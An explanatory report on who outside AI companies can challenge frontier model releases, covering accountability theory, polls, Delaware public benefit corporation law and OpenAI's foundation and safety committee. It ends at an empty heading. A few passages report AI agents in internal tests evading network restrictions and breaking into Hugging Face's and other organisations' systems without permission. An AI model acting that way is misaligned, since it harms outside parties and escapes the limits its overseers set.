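# Public standing over frontier AI release decisions, compared with corporate boards and trusts

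## What a release decision is and what standing over it would mean

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Most people use such models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model, but at first only the developer has it. A release decision determines who else may use the model, with what safeguards and from when. Decisions to withhold or withdraw a model are also release decisions.

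Developers mostly make release decisions themselves. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) found no common standard for a responsible release and no body responsible for writing one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes little change in the position of outsiders since then. It reports that at most frontier laboratories they can question a decision, warn against it or publish criticism of it, but cannot stop it.

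Public standing would change that position. It means that people outside the company have a right to take part in a release decision or to challenge it, and that the company cannot cancel this right. What the right would have to include depends on exactly what a company decides and which of its decisions it can reverse.

### The separate decisions in a release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as determining whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. A company can make these decisions at different times for different users. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. Solaiman recounts that the company released it in four sizes over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms.

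A company first lets its own staff, and increasingly its own software agents, use the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places this step upstream of public release because in-house use shapes which products exist later and how soon. Public criticism sometimes pushes companies to repair a product, but outsiders cannot criticize a system they have not seen. Internal use can still harm them. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. OpenAI could switch off its agents but could not undo the intrusion.

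Chosen partners usually get access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of such partners, since the developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. General access reaches more people, but as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that staged release and controlled access, as earlier researchers conceived them, are still choices a developer makes about its own interface. The company therefore decides whether to cut back access, and a member of the public who wants it to do so depends on its agreement.

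Publishing the weights differs from other forms of release because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this one-directional. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes models openly, produced the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. After publication, the developer no longer sees who runs the model or for what. Users can train it further and remove its safeguards, one altered copy can spread to many people, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. The framework adds that the largest models need so much computing power and skill that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them. It also lists benefits of publishing weights, including independent checks on a developer's claims and the option of keeping sensitive data on one's own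 premises.

A company can also lose control of the release decision. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, but according to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

Every other release decision also involves choosing a level of safeguards, which covers the requests the model refuses, how closely the company monitors users and how fast they may send queries. The company can change these settings at any time on a hosted model, but can only choose the initial settings on a published one. It can also shut down a hosted service in an afternoon, whereas taking down a download page does not affect copies already made. Even a complete withdrawal does not undo attacks that users have already carried out, and it leaves businesses that had come to depend on the model without it.

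Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from this that when nobody can reverse a decision, control over it exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. They also warn that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A right that begins on launch day would therefore start after the other decisions had been made.

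### Accountability and contestation

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In everyday use the word means little more than good conduct, and Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough that an observer could check whether accountability was present. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, condenses Bovens's definition into three conditions (information, debate and judgement) and applies them to existing AI governance. He gives his highest rating to the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that contain AI, under which manufacturers submit evidence before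 sale, advisory committees debate it, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost stresses that the ratings are one analyst's judgements.

For Bovens, consequences can include public embarrassment or a veto with which the forum blocks or amends a decision, as well as fines. Unless some consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information. He treats accountability as retrospective, which is a problem for AI because an answer given after the weights are public comes too late to protect anyone from them. But he also gives the example of a parliamentary committee that can make a minister justify a negotiating position before the minister leaves for Brussels, and the minister may have to change it. A forum for irreversible releases would have to work like that committee.

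The political philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which defines freedom as non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this as independence from arbitrary power. On this view, people who live at another's mercy are unfree even if they are treated well, so a company's good intentions are not enough to make the people under its power free. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors. They act as authors by shaping policy through elections. Contestation lets them also act as editors, who can challenge a decision "with some prospect of success" and get it amended or rejected if reasons that the whole community recognises do not support it. To do this, they need a shared stock of such reasons, a decision-maker whose grounds are on record, and a forum that the different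 sides trust to be impartial.

Rost uses the idea to test whether affected people keep a practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions. He finds this ability inadequate for American defendants whose sentencing judges consult a proprietary risk score, because they cannot inspect the algorithm or contest its inputs and their only recourse is general appellate review.

Pettit wrote about governments, and whether a company owes outsiders anything comparable is a separate dispute. Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply his idea to AI companies in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They define the relevant public as people and groups outside a firm who are affected by its products, depend on them or have an interest in their deployment. They do not want every decision to be equally open to everyone. This limit is sensible because a general-purpose model affects nearly everybody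 a little.

### The five powers

Bovens's conditions and Pettit's test together suggest five powers that people outside a company would need over a release. Neither author proposed this list, which this report uses as its standard.

- To know in time: people learn of a planned decision, and of what it could do to them, while the company can still change it.
- To be heard: they can put evidence and objections to whoever decides.
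- To get reasons: the decision-maker has to answer on the record.
- To have the decision reviewed independently: a body under neither side's control examines it, including the evidence that only the company holds.
- To have it changed or stopped: that body, or another acting on its findings, can delay, amend, block or reverse the decision.

Most of this comes from the two theories. Justification and consequences come from Bovens, and the impartial forum comes from Pettit. The words "in time" are there mainly because publishing weights can't be undone, though Pettit (2024) speaks of contesting proposals as well as decisions. The last power gives no individual a veto. It requires that a person be able to start a review and that the review be able to lead to more than an acknowledgment.

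The powers depend on one another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some rules, including European ones, already require companies to state in a model report why they are going ahead. This requirement helps an outsider only if she can read the reasons and do something about bad ones.

A power to stop a release can influence a company even when nobody uses it. In Pettit's example, editors control a newspaper even on days when they change nothing, because the writers know that they could. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as an unproven claim, and would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge. The two views are compatible, because a company will anticipate a veto only if it expects the veto to work, and a test is one way to create that expectation.

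### Lawsuits, transparency, consultation and state control

Lawyers use "standing" for the right to bring a particular complaint before a court. Legal standing can be one route to public standing, but it is narrower. Someone harmed by a model may be able to sue for damages without having had any say in its release. A public hearing could give a real say to people who have no right to sue.

Transparency gives people material for a challenge but does not oblige anyone to hear it. Bovens makes this point about open government, and *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a related one about the constitution Anthropic has published for its Claude models. Anthropic is open in that document about being the one who decides, but this openness does not make the decision legitimate. Even a full record of who approved a release, and over whose warning, provides only what Rosenbacke and colleagues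 call answerability. Naming the person who approved it has no practical effect if the record cannot lead to consequences.

Consultation is harder to distinguish from standing, because it lets people speak. In 2023 Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model. Cohen and Suzor object that in company-run exercises like this, the company selects the questions and keeps the right to judge which answers are feasible. Pettit counts consultation as a real check when a rule obliges the decision-maker to consult. Under such a rule, the decision-maker cannot call off the consultation, as a company can when it consults voluntarily.

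A government can stop a release, which outsiders cannot do. If an official does so by private order, gives no reasons and hears no appeal, the government controls the company but the public gains none of the five powers. Bovens classes direct orders as control without accountability. Elections do not make up for this, because voters judge a government on everything at once. Pettit adds that elections are good at bringing forward policies the public might want, but that contestation is needed to catch policies that serve insiders. The worry about insiders has some basis here, because Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate companies they depend on for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. State control is a form of public standing only where the state must answer for its decision about the model.

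### Three invented cases

A hospital's patient records may run on software with an undiscovered flaw, and a new model may be able to find and exploit such flaws for users with little training. The hospital's most urgent need is to learn of the risk in time to act. A public warning would tip off attackers, so the warning would have to go privately to the software's maker or to a security agency acting for the hospital. The hospital also needs to be consulted, since only hospitals can say how long a repair takes when wards cannot go offline. Somebody must also be able to order a delay or stronger safeguards before the weights are released, because being warned or consulted after that would do the hospital little good. Hosting the model instead of releasing its weights offers only limited protection, because the company can cut off an attacker but cannot recall stolen records.

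Independent review also matters to the hospital because only the company knows what its model can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the resulting circular problem, in which regulators need information to oversee the company, but only oversight could force the company to disclose it. The hospital might also want to use the model to search its own systems for weaknesses, so it could object to the order in which people get access rather than to release itself.

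A small security firm might want a model that the developer has released only to a few large partners. Its wish to buy the model is a private preference, which has no weight under Pettit's test. A complaint that the developer chose its own investors and left out equally careful firms would count, because anyone could recognise favouritism as a bad reason. To make that complaint, the firm has to know that the model exists, and Solaiman notes that outsiders may not know this about fully closed systems. It then needs a hearing, reasons for the decision and an independent review of the criteria. The fitting remedy is a fresh decision on fair terms. A power to force general release would go too far, because it would put the hospital's records at risk to satisfy a customer.

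The last case is a resident of a country with no frontier company. She falls within Cohen and Suzor's public, since a model can affect her job, her bank or her country's elections wherever its developer is based. Published weights may even serve her better than a hosted service, because local programmers can adapt them to a language the developer has ignored. She needs all five powers but can hardly use any of them alone, because she has no vote where the company is based and probably no practical access to the courts there. Pettit proposes that people in her position be represented by their own governments and by campaigning organisations, before international bodies with channels of appeal, on the condition that no country or group of countries dominates the body. This condition is hard to meet when only a few countries have frontier developers, and her government may have no part in the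 decision.

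## Whether the public is owed a say in releases

The argument for giving the public a say runs in four steps.

1. A release imposes serious risks on people who did not choose them.
2. People exposed to such a decision have a right to some control over it.
3. Markets and the goodwill of companies do not give them that control.
4. A public institution must therefore provide it.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second and fourth steps.

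### Risks that people did not choose

Developers admit that their products can hurt bystanders. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. Some bystanders have already suffered harm. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' working systems without permission.

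Those intrusions happened during testing, so control over releases alone would not have prevented them. They show what capable models can do to outsiders, but not how often a released model with safeguards does it. Estimates of the worst harms are much less firm. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for failures in the company's safety methods, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. This is one person's judgement about AI as a whole, and nobody can divide it among individual releases.

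A critic can object that ordinary products also endanger bystanders. Cars kill pedestrians, who get no hearing before a new car goes on sale. Car makers do have to meet public safety rules that they did not write, which weakens the comparison. But it still shows that an unchosen risk alone does not justify a hearing on every product. The risk must also be large or hard to undo, and not addressed by existing rules. A small update to a hosted model may add no risk, while publishing the weights of a model with new hacking skills would probably add some.

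### Why exposure might give a right to control

The second step usually rests on what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces it to the basic intuition that a person should want a say in decisions that significantly affect her life. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to software that influences loans and university admissions, and argues for letting citizens deliberate on a system's data, its objectives and the means of redress.

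The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its most demanding form in 2007 and restates it in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011). He includes everyone whom any possible outcome would probably affect. The vote can't be limited to the people whom the decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on the outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. Under his rule, a hospital whose software a new model could break into would count even though the developer might decide to keep the model private. Goodin accepts that this leads to a worldwide vote on almost everything. He concedes that such a vote may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people's sympathies are as limited as they are now.

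Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong property rights, thought it absurd that people should have a say in a decision just because it affects them. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, repeats his example of four men who propose to one woman. Her answer deeply affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A company could similarly argue that the decision to release its model is its own to make, even though other people care about it.

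Fung replies by narrowing the principle to organisations whose decisions regularly or deeply affect a person's important interests. This covers private corporations but not marriages. He also counts indirect influence, such as acting through a delegate, so the principle doesn't require a vote. The narrower version still seems too broad. A publishing house that rejects a writer's only book may affect her deeply, but few people would give her a share in its decision. Her case differs from the hospital's in the kind of effect, since the hospital faces an injury rather than a lost opportunity.

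*Defining the demos* also treats injury as important but draws a different conclusion. People are ordinarily not free to injure others, and the article proposes similar limits on groups instead of enlarging the group that decides. For AI, that would mean a law against dangerous releases, with companies free to choose within it. This is a good objection, but somebody still has to write the law and judge whether a particular model breaks it. Developers and outsiders will often disagree about that, and the people at risk have an interest in being heard when they do.

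Being affected by a release does not obviously entitle everyone to an equal say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* makes this point about any right that rests on interests, and *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a version of the principle in which influence is proportional to a person's stake. Under that version, a hospital with a large stake in the release would have more influence than someone who will hardly ever encounter the model. A hearing can reflect such differences more easily than a ballot.

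Non-domination also supports the second step. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to the power of AI companies, including power they never use. If a developer may publish a dangerous model tomorrow without asking anyone, the hospital depends on the developer's restraint even if the model is never published. The remedy is a check on the developer's power, which need not give the hospital a share in the decision. Critics can reply that every driver has the power to run someone over. But drivers answer to laws they cannot change themselves, so the comparison holds only if something similar binds AI developers.

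### Markets, goodwill and Abiri's argument

Dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, and companies sometimes respond to that pressure. *Digital Domination* notes that customers often prefer more control over their data, which gives companies a commercial reason to offer it. But a hospital that loses its records because somebody else used a model can't apply this pressure, since it didn't buy the model. Buying a product also reveals little about what the buyer thinks it does to other people. In an October 2026 survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society while 50% called it good for them personally.

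Investors could in principle punish a reckless release, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors mostly reward speed. Their paper cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to sell its models soon.

AI companies have voluntarily made some real concessions. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI promised the same. The companies could later withdraw these promises. They also differ over how much risk is acceptable, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved how to make their criteria consistent enough for outsiders to compare.

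Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that even lasting goodwill would not be enough. In *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), he criticises the constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude, for a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has authority over the principles that govern AI. In his view, law gets its authority from a community that argues about its rules and recognises them as its own, and a company that writes such rules by itself is asking the public to trust it with political choices. He proposes that citizens draft a constitution that developers must use for every frontier model operating in their jurisdiction.

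*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) supports this with results from Anthropic's 2023 experiment in public rule-writing. The participants' principles overlapped with the company's by roughly half. A model trained on the participants' principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. This suggests that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the company had invited the participants, so the experiment doesn't show that they had any authority to decide for everyone else. Anthropic's 79-page constitution of January 2026 does not mention the experiment.

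*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about how models behave, not when companies release them. Abiri's complaint carries over to releases fairly easily, because companies also write their own release policies. His definition of legitimacy, a widespread belief that power is rightfully exercised, is a more serious limit. By that definition, a public that was happy to leave releases to companies would have no grounds for complaint. His argument explains why a careful company may still face a backlash, but a right to take part has to be based on the all-affected principle or non-domination.

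### Whether a public institution would do better

A public body may also fail where markets and goodwill have failed. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Abiri concludes that such questions should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO" and that only public institutions can settle them. Yet in this dispute the public institution wanted fewer limits than the company did. Similarly, Austin reports that President Trump threatened frontier companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development.

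In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 U.S. adults, two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

The best reply is to narrow the fourth step to the claim that only a public authority, normally through law, can create a right that a company cannot cancel. This does not imply that the government of the day should make the release decision. Fung doubts that states can protect people's interests by themselves, and would also let people influence companies and international bodies directly.

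### What opinion polls measure

Polls in 2026 found wide support for caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that when 1,002 registered voters were asked to choose a priority for regulation, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

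People agree less about who should be in charge. In the May Fox survey, 54% gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry and 51% gave it to the federal government. In a December 2025 survey of 1,001 voters, covered in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, respondents split between the industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%).

Survey results also depend on wording. The December survey asked people to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose care. But most of the 2,051 adults interviewed in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) said that the US must develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted development to slow down. A question that forces a choice between two goals can't show that many people want both.

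None of these results concerns a right to challenge a release, and even a poll about such a right would only show demand for it. If support for caution fell to 20% after a popular product launch, the hospital would be in as much danger as before and its claim would be as strong. A majority can also want something to which it has no right, such as free use of a company's model. Cohen and Suzor point out that a threat which falls mainly on a marginalised group may never attract a majority. The surveys help predict whether a legislature would act, but they don't show whether it should, and they asked only Americans.

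### Expertise, speed and the cost of delay

Judging a frontier model takes skills that few people have, and a public vote cannot establish whether a model can write working attack software. Pettit worries that voters in a mass ballot would lack the time and information to resist an organised interest group. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, answers with a division of labour in which the public sets values and priorities and experts carry them out. This fits Altman's trade-off between benefit and harm well, since engineering expertise cannot settle how much harm a given benefit is worth. The division is less clean in practice, because people cannot weigh a risk they do not understand, and whoever explains it can influence their answer. Cohen and Suzor therefore make access to independent information a condition of any real challenge.

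Speed is a harder problem, because a newer model may replace the one under review before the review ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI to build AI. Even OpenAI's own engineers, who saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026, did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside reviewer with less access is unlikely to have been faster.

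Part of the answer is to set the rules in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices reach a preset level. A review could likewise start when a model reaches a stated capability, so that minor versions pass without one. The newspaper editors in Pettit's example similarly issue guidelines instead of correcting every article. A fixed threshold will still miss dangers that nobody foresaw. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) would let the public raise problems collectively after deployment, on the ground that democracy includes the ability to revoke consent. That helps with a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw, but it comes too late once the weights are published.

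Delaying a release also harms people. If a model would speed up the search for a treatment, some patients will die during a review that they never asked for. Businesses lose income, and the hospital itself may be waiting for the model to find flaws in its software. Under the all-affected principle, these people also have a claim, so the objection is a reason to hear them alongside those who fear the release. A patient's death is as irreversible as the publication of a model's weights, which defenders of review often cite. Reviewers should have to consider the harms of delay, and some releases should go ahead quickly because of them.

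### Ownership and speech

A company that has paid to develop a model can reasonably call it its property. Ownership normally includes deciding whom to sell to, and investors would put up less money if outsiders could overrule that decision. But ownership has never included a right to injure other people, so the hospital has a stronger claim than a would-be customer. The property argument is strongest against demands that a company share a model it would rather keep.

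An American company might also argue that publishing a model is a form of speech. That argument would be strongest against a licensing rule, which would require the company to get permission before publishing and might be unconstitutional. A duty to hear objections restricts the company less, though a duty to publish reasons would still compel it to speak.

### Which public counts

Goodin would give nearly everyone a say, including future people, whose interests guardians might represent. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts his reading of the principle as the only coherent one, but notes that the principle then cannot draw boundaries between groups, which was its original purpose. Fung dislikes the result because each person's influence in a worldwide electorate would be tiny. He imagines two neighbouring towns that decide their own affairs until one builds power plants whose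 toxins drift into the other. The affected town's residents then gain a claim to influence the town with the plants. For Fung, membership therefore changes as the effects of decisions change.

Fung's approach works well once the effects are visible. With a general-purpose model they may not be, because the affected public keeps changing as people find new uses, as Cohen and Suzor note. Somebody deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider people who might be affected, which is again the wide group Goodin describes.

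Abiri locates authority in a particular community with shared meanings, which suggests smaller publics. His approach could work country by country for hosted models, because a developer can offer a service with one set of safeguards in one country and withhold it in another. Published weights cross every border, so one country's approval exposes all the others. A national public therefore has a good claim to decide about services offered to it, but not to approve published weights on everyone's behalf. *Digital Domination* concludes that "the people" must extend across national lines, and a proposed global assembly would be one attempt to achieve this.

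Uncertainty about who a release affects is a weak reason to give the public no say. It matters most for voting, where each extra voter dilutes the others' votes. A body that hears evidence loses little by listening to a few people who turn out to be unaffected.

### Rivals abroad

If one company waits for a review, a foreign competitor may release a similar model first. The public would then face the same danger from a developer that ignores outside views, and the careful company would have lost its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace but accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

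This is a strong argument against long delays when a rival is close behind. It is weaker against requirements to give notice, hold hearings and state reasons, which a company can meet while it runs its usual tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recall that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile sites in 1987. This shows that rivals can agree to checks, but two governments had to arrange them, and Amodei considers the higher forms of global agreement on AI unlikely. Until such an agreement exists, a national review body would have to ask in each case whether its refusal would protect anyone.

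### Standing without a vote on every model

The argument supports some standing for people who face serious harm from a release. They have a claim to learn of the release, object to it and get an answer that an independent body can check. If the harm would be irreversible, non-domination also requires that someone other than the company can stop the release. None of this requires a public vote on each model, and Pettit gives a reason to avoid one.

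He shows that consistent voters can produce an inconsistent result. Applied to a release, his example looks like this:

| Voter | This model can break into hospital systems | A model that can do so should be held back | Hold this model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but the group accepts both grounds for holding the model back and then votes against holding it back. A hospital that asked for the reasons would find none it could contest. According to Pettit, no procedure that treats all voters and all questions even-handedly can rule out such results for every set of beliefs voters might hold. He therefore prefers representatives, with only occasional referendums, because a smaller body can notice the contradiction and reconsider.

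Such a body could still have its own veto. The four-step argument does not settle whether its refusal should be final, or how many deaths from delay would justify putting someone else's hospital at risk.

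## Corporate boards and public benefit corporations

A company's board can already block the release of a model, because the chief executive reports to the board. Directors can delay the release, attach conditions to it or dismiss the executive. How much this helps the public depends on who elects the directors, who can remove them and who can sue them.

In an ordinary American corporation, the power to hold directors accountable belongs mostly to the stockholders. They elect the directors, can usually vote them out, and can bring a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Directors owe fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties of care and loyalty, to the corporation and its stockholders. A hospital harmed by the company's product may be able to sue the company for compensation, but it cannot vote in board elections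 or sue the directors for giving its interests too little weight.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider the interests of other people as well as those of shareholders. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations.

### The Delaware statute

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. Almost any good effect on people other than stockholders qualifies, including artistic, medical and scientific effects. Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

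The second item appears to cover the hospital, but under the same section, directors owe no duty to people because the company's conduct affects them or because they have an interest in the public benefit. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and even when stockholders challenge a balancing decision, the test favors the directors. The decision passes if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

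Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over such a decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. Without a conflict, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate says it does. Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so a director who balances badly will usually pay no damages.

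Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results and an assessment of its success. The company owes the report only to its stockholders, although its certificate or bylaws can require publication, more frequent reports or the use of an outside standard. Even a published report would come too late to help anyone contest a particular release.

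Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Delaware sets no such minimum for derivative suits against ordinary corporations, according to a law casebook on the H2O platform. A company that becomes a public benefit corporation therefore takes on a duty towards outsiders but makes that duty harder for its own stockholders to enforce.

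This design has a reasonable defence. Almost any decision disappoints someone, and if everyone affected could sue, a board might face one suit from the hospital for releasing a model and another from patients for delaying it. The statute also leaves an informed board with little to fear from stockholders if it withholds a lucrative model for the public's sake, because the law requires it to weigh more than their financial interests. However, outsiders have no way to make a careless board withhold a model.

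### The hospital and a small stockholder

Suppose an unlisted public benefit corporation has 500 million shares worth $1,000 each. It plans to publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital systems. A hospital objects, and so does a retired engineer who owns 3,000 shares, worth $3 million. The company publishes the weights anyway, and an attack costs the hospital $40 million.

The hospital owns no shares, so it cannot sue over the balance, however large its loss. The engineer cannot sue alone because he owns 0.0006% of the shares and would need 2%, which is 10 million shares worth $10 billion. It would take 3,334 stockholders with holdings the size of his, suing together, to reach that threshold.

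If the company listed its shares and the price stayed the same, the threshold would fall to $2 million and the engineer could sue alone. He would still have to meet the other conditions for a derivative suit, including having owned shares when the company made the decision. The hospital therefore could not gain the right to sue by buying shares after the attack. If it bought 2,000 shares before the release, it would be suing as a stockholder, and any damages would go to the company.

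The engineer would probably still lose. If the directors had read the test results, heard the objections and had no personal stake in the outcome, a court would ask only whether any sensible person could have approved the release. A board that expected large sales and thought an attack unlikely would probably pass that test. To stop the release, the engineer would also need to know about it beforehand, and the statute does not require the company to tell him.

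### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. After both attorneys general obtained conditions, Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection in October 2025, and California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the deal in court.

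OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or to give other stockholders a vote on directors. The foundation has no stockholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

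The memorandum also says that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard the stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than section 365, under which directors must always weigh profit. It makes it hard for stockholders to win a suit over sales lost to caution.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The California memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

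In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan and named the approval right as the most important change. But it noted that a September 2024 document, which OpenAI has not published, apparently sets out the committee's full powers. Outsiders therefore cannot check exactly what the committee may do.

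The group also found that other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the common equity, worth some $130 billion. If it had voted all its shares against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have had to vote in favor. The other stockholders' removal power was therefore weak at first, but it would grow if new share sales reduced the foundation's stake.

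| | Appoint the company's directors | Remove them | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation board | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Other stockholders | No | Up to a third of the board a year | No |
| Attorneys general | No | No | Only by acting against the foundation's directors |
| A hospital at risk | No | No | No |

The foundation and the company are less separate than the table suggests. At the restructuring, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second foundation-only director within a year. In Bovens's terms, the actor and the forum are largely the same people. OpenAI promised annual training on the different duties of the two roles, which may help honest directors keep them apart but does not give the directors an independent overseer.

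Money may also influence the foundation. It will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The mission-only rule prohibits the committee from considering this gain, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that the gain had influenced a judgement about risk.

### What the attorneys general can do for the public

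The foundation's directors owe duties to the charity's public beneficiaries, but the company's directors owe no duties to the hospital. The Delaware Department of Justice says the state's attorney general represents these beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". On paper, the attorney general therefore represents even residents of countries with no frontier AI company.

*Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. This is the closest any arrangement at OpenAI comes to letting someone outside the company stop a release. But a member of the public, such as a hospital, can only ask an attorney general to act, and the memorandum with the California Attorney General gives it no right to an answer. Only the state and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and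 they can end it if both consent in writing.

The attorneys general may also learn of a release too late. California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, a reduction in the foundation's rights or a move of headquarters out of the state. It also gets advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. Neither rule applies to releases. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and foundation board members twice a year, but OpenAI could plan and launch a model between two meetings.

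The public gets a report at least once a year on the company's progress towards its mission. This is more than section 366 requires, but the report gives the hospital no chance to object before a launch.

### Google, Meta and xAI

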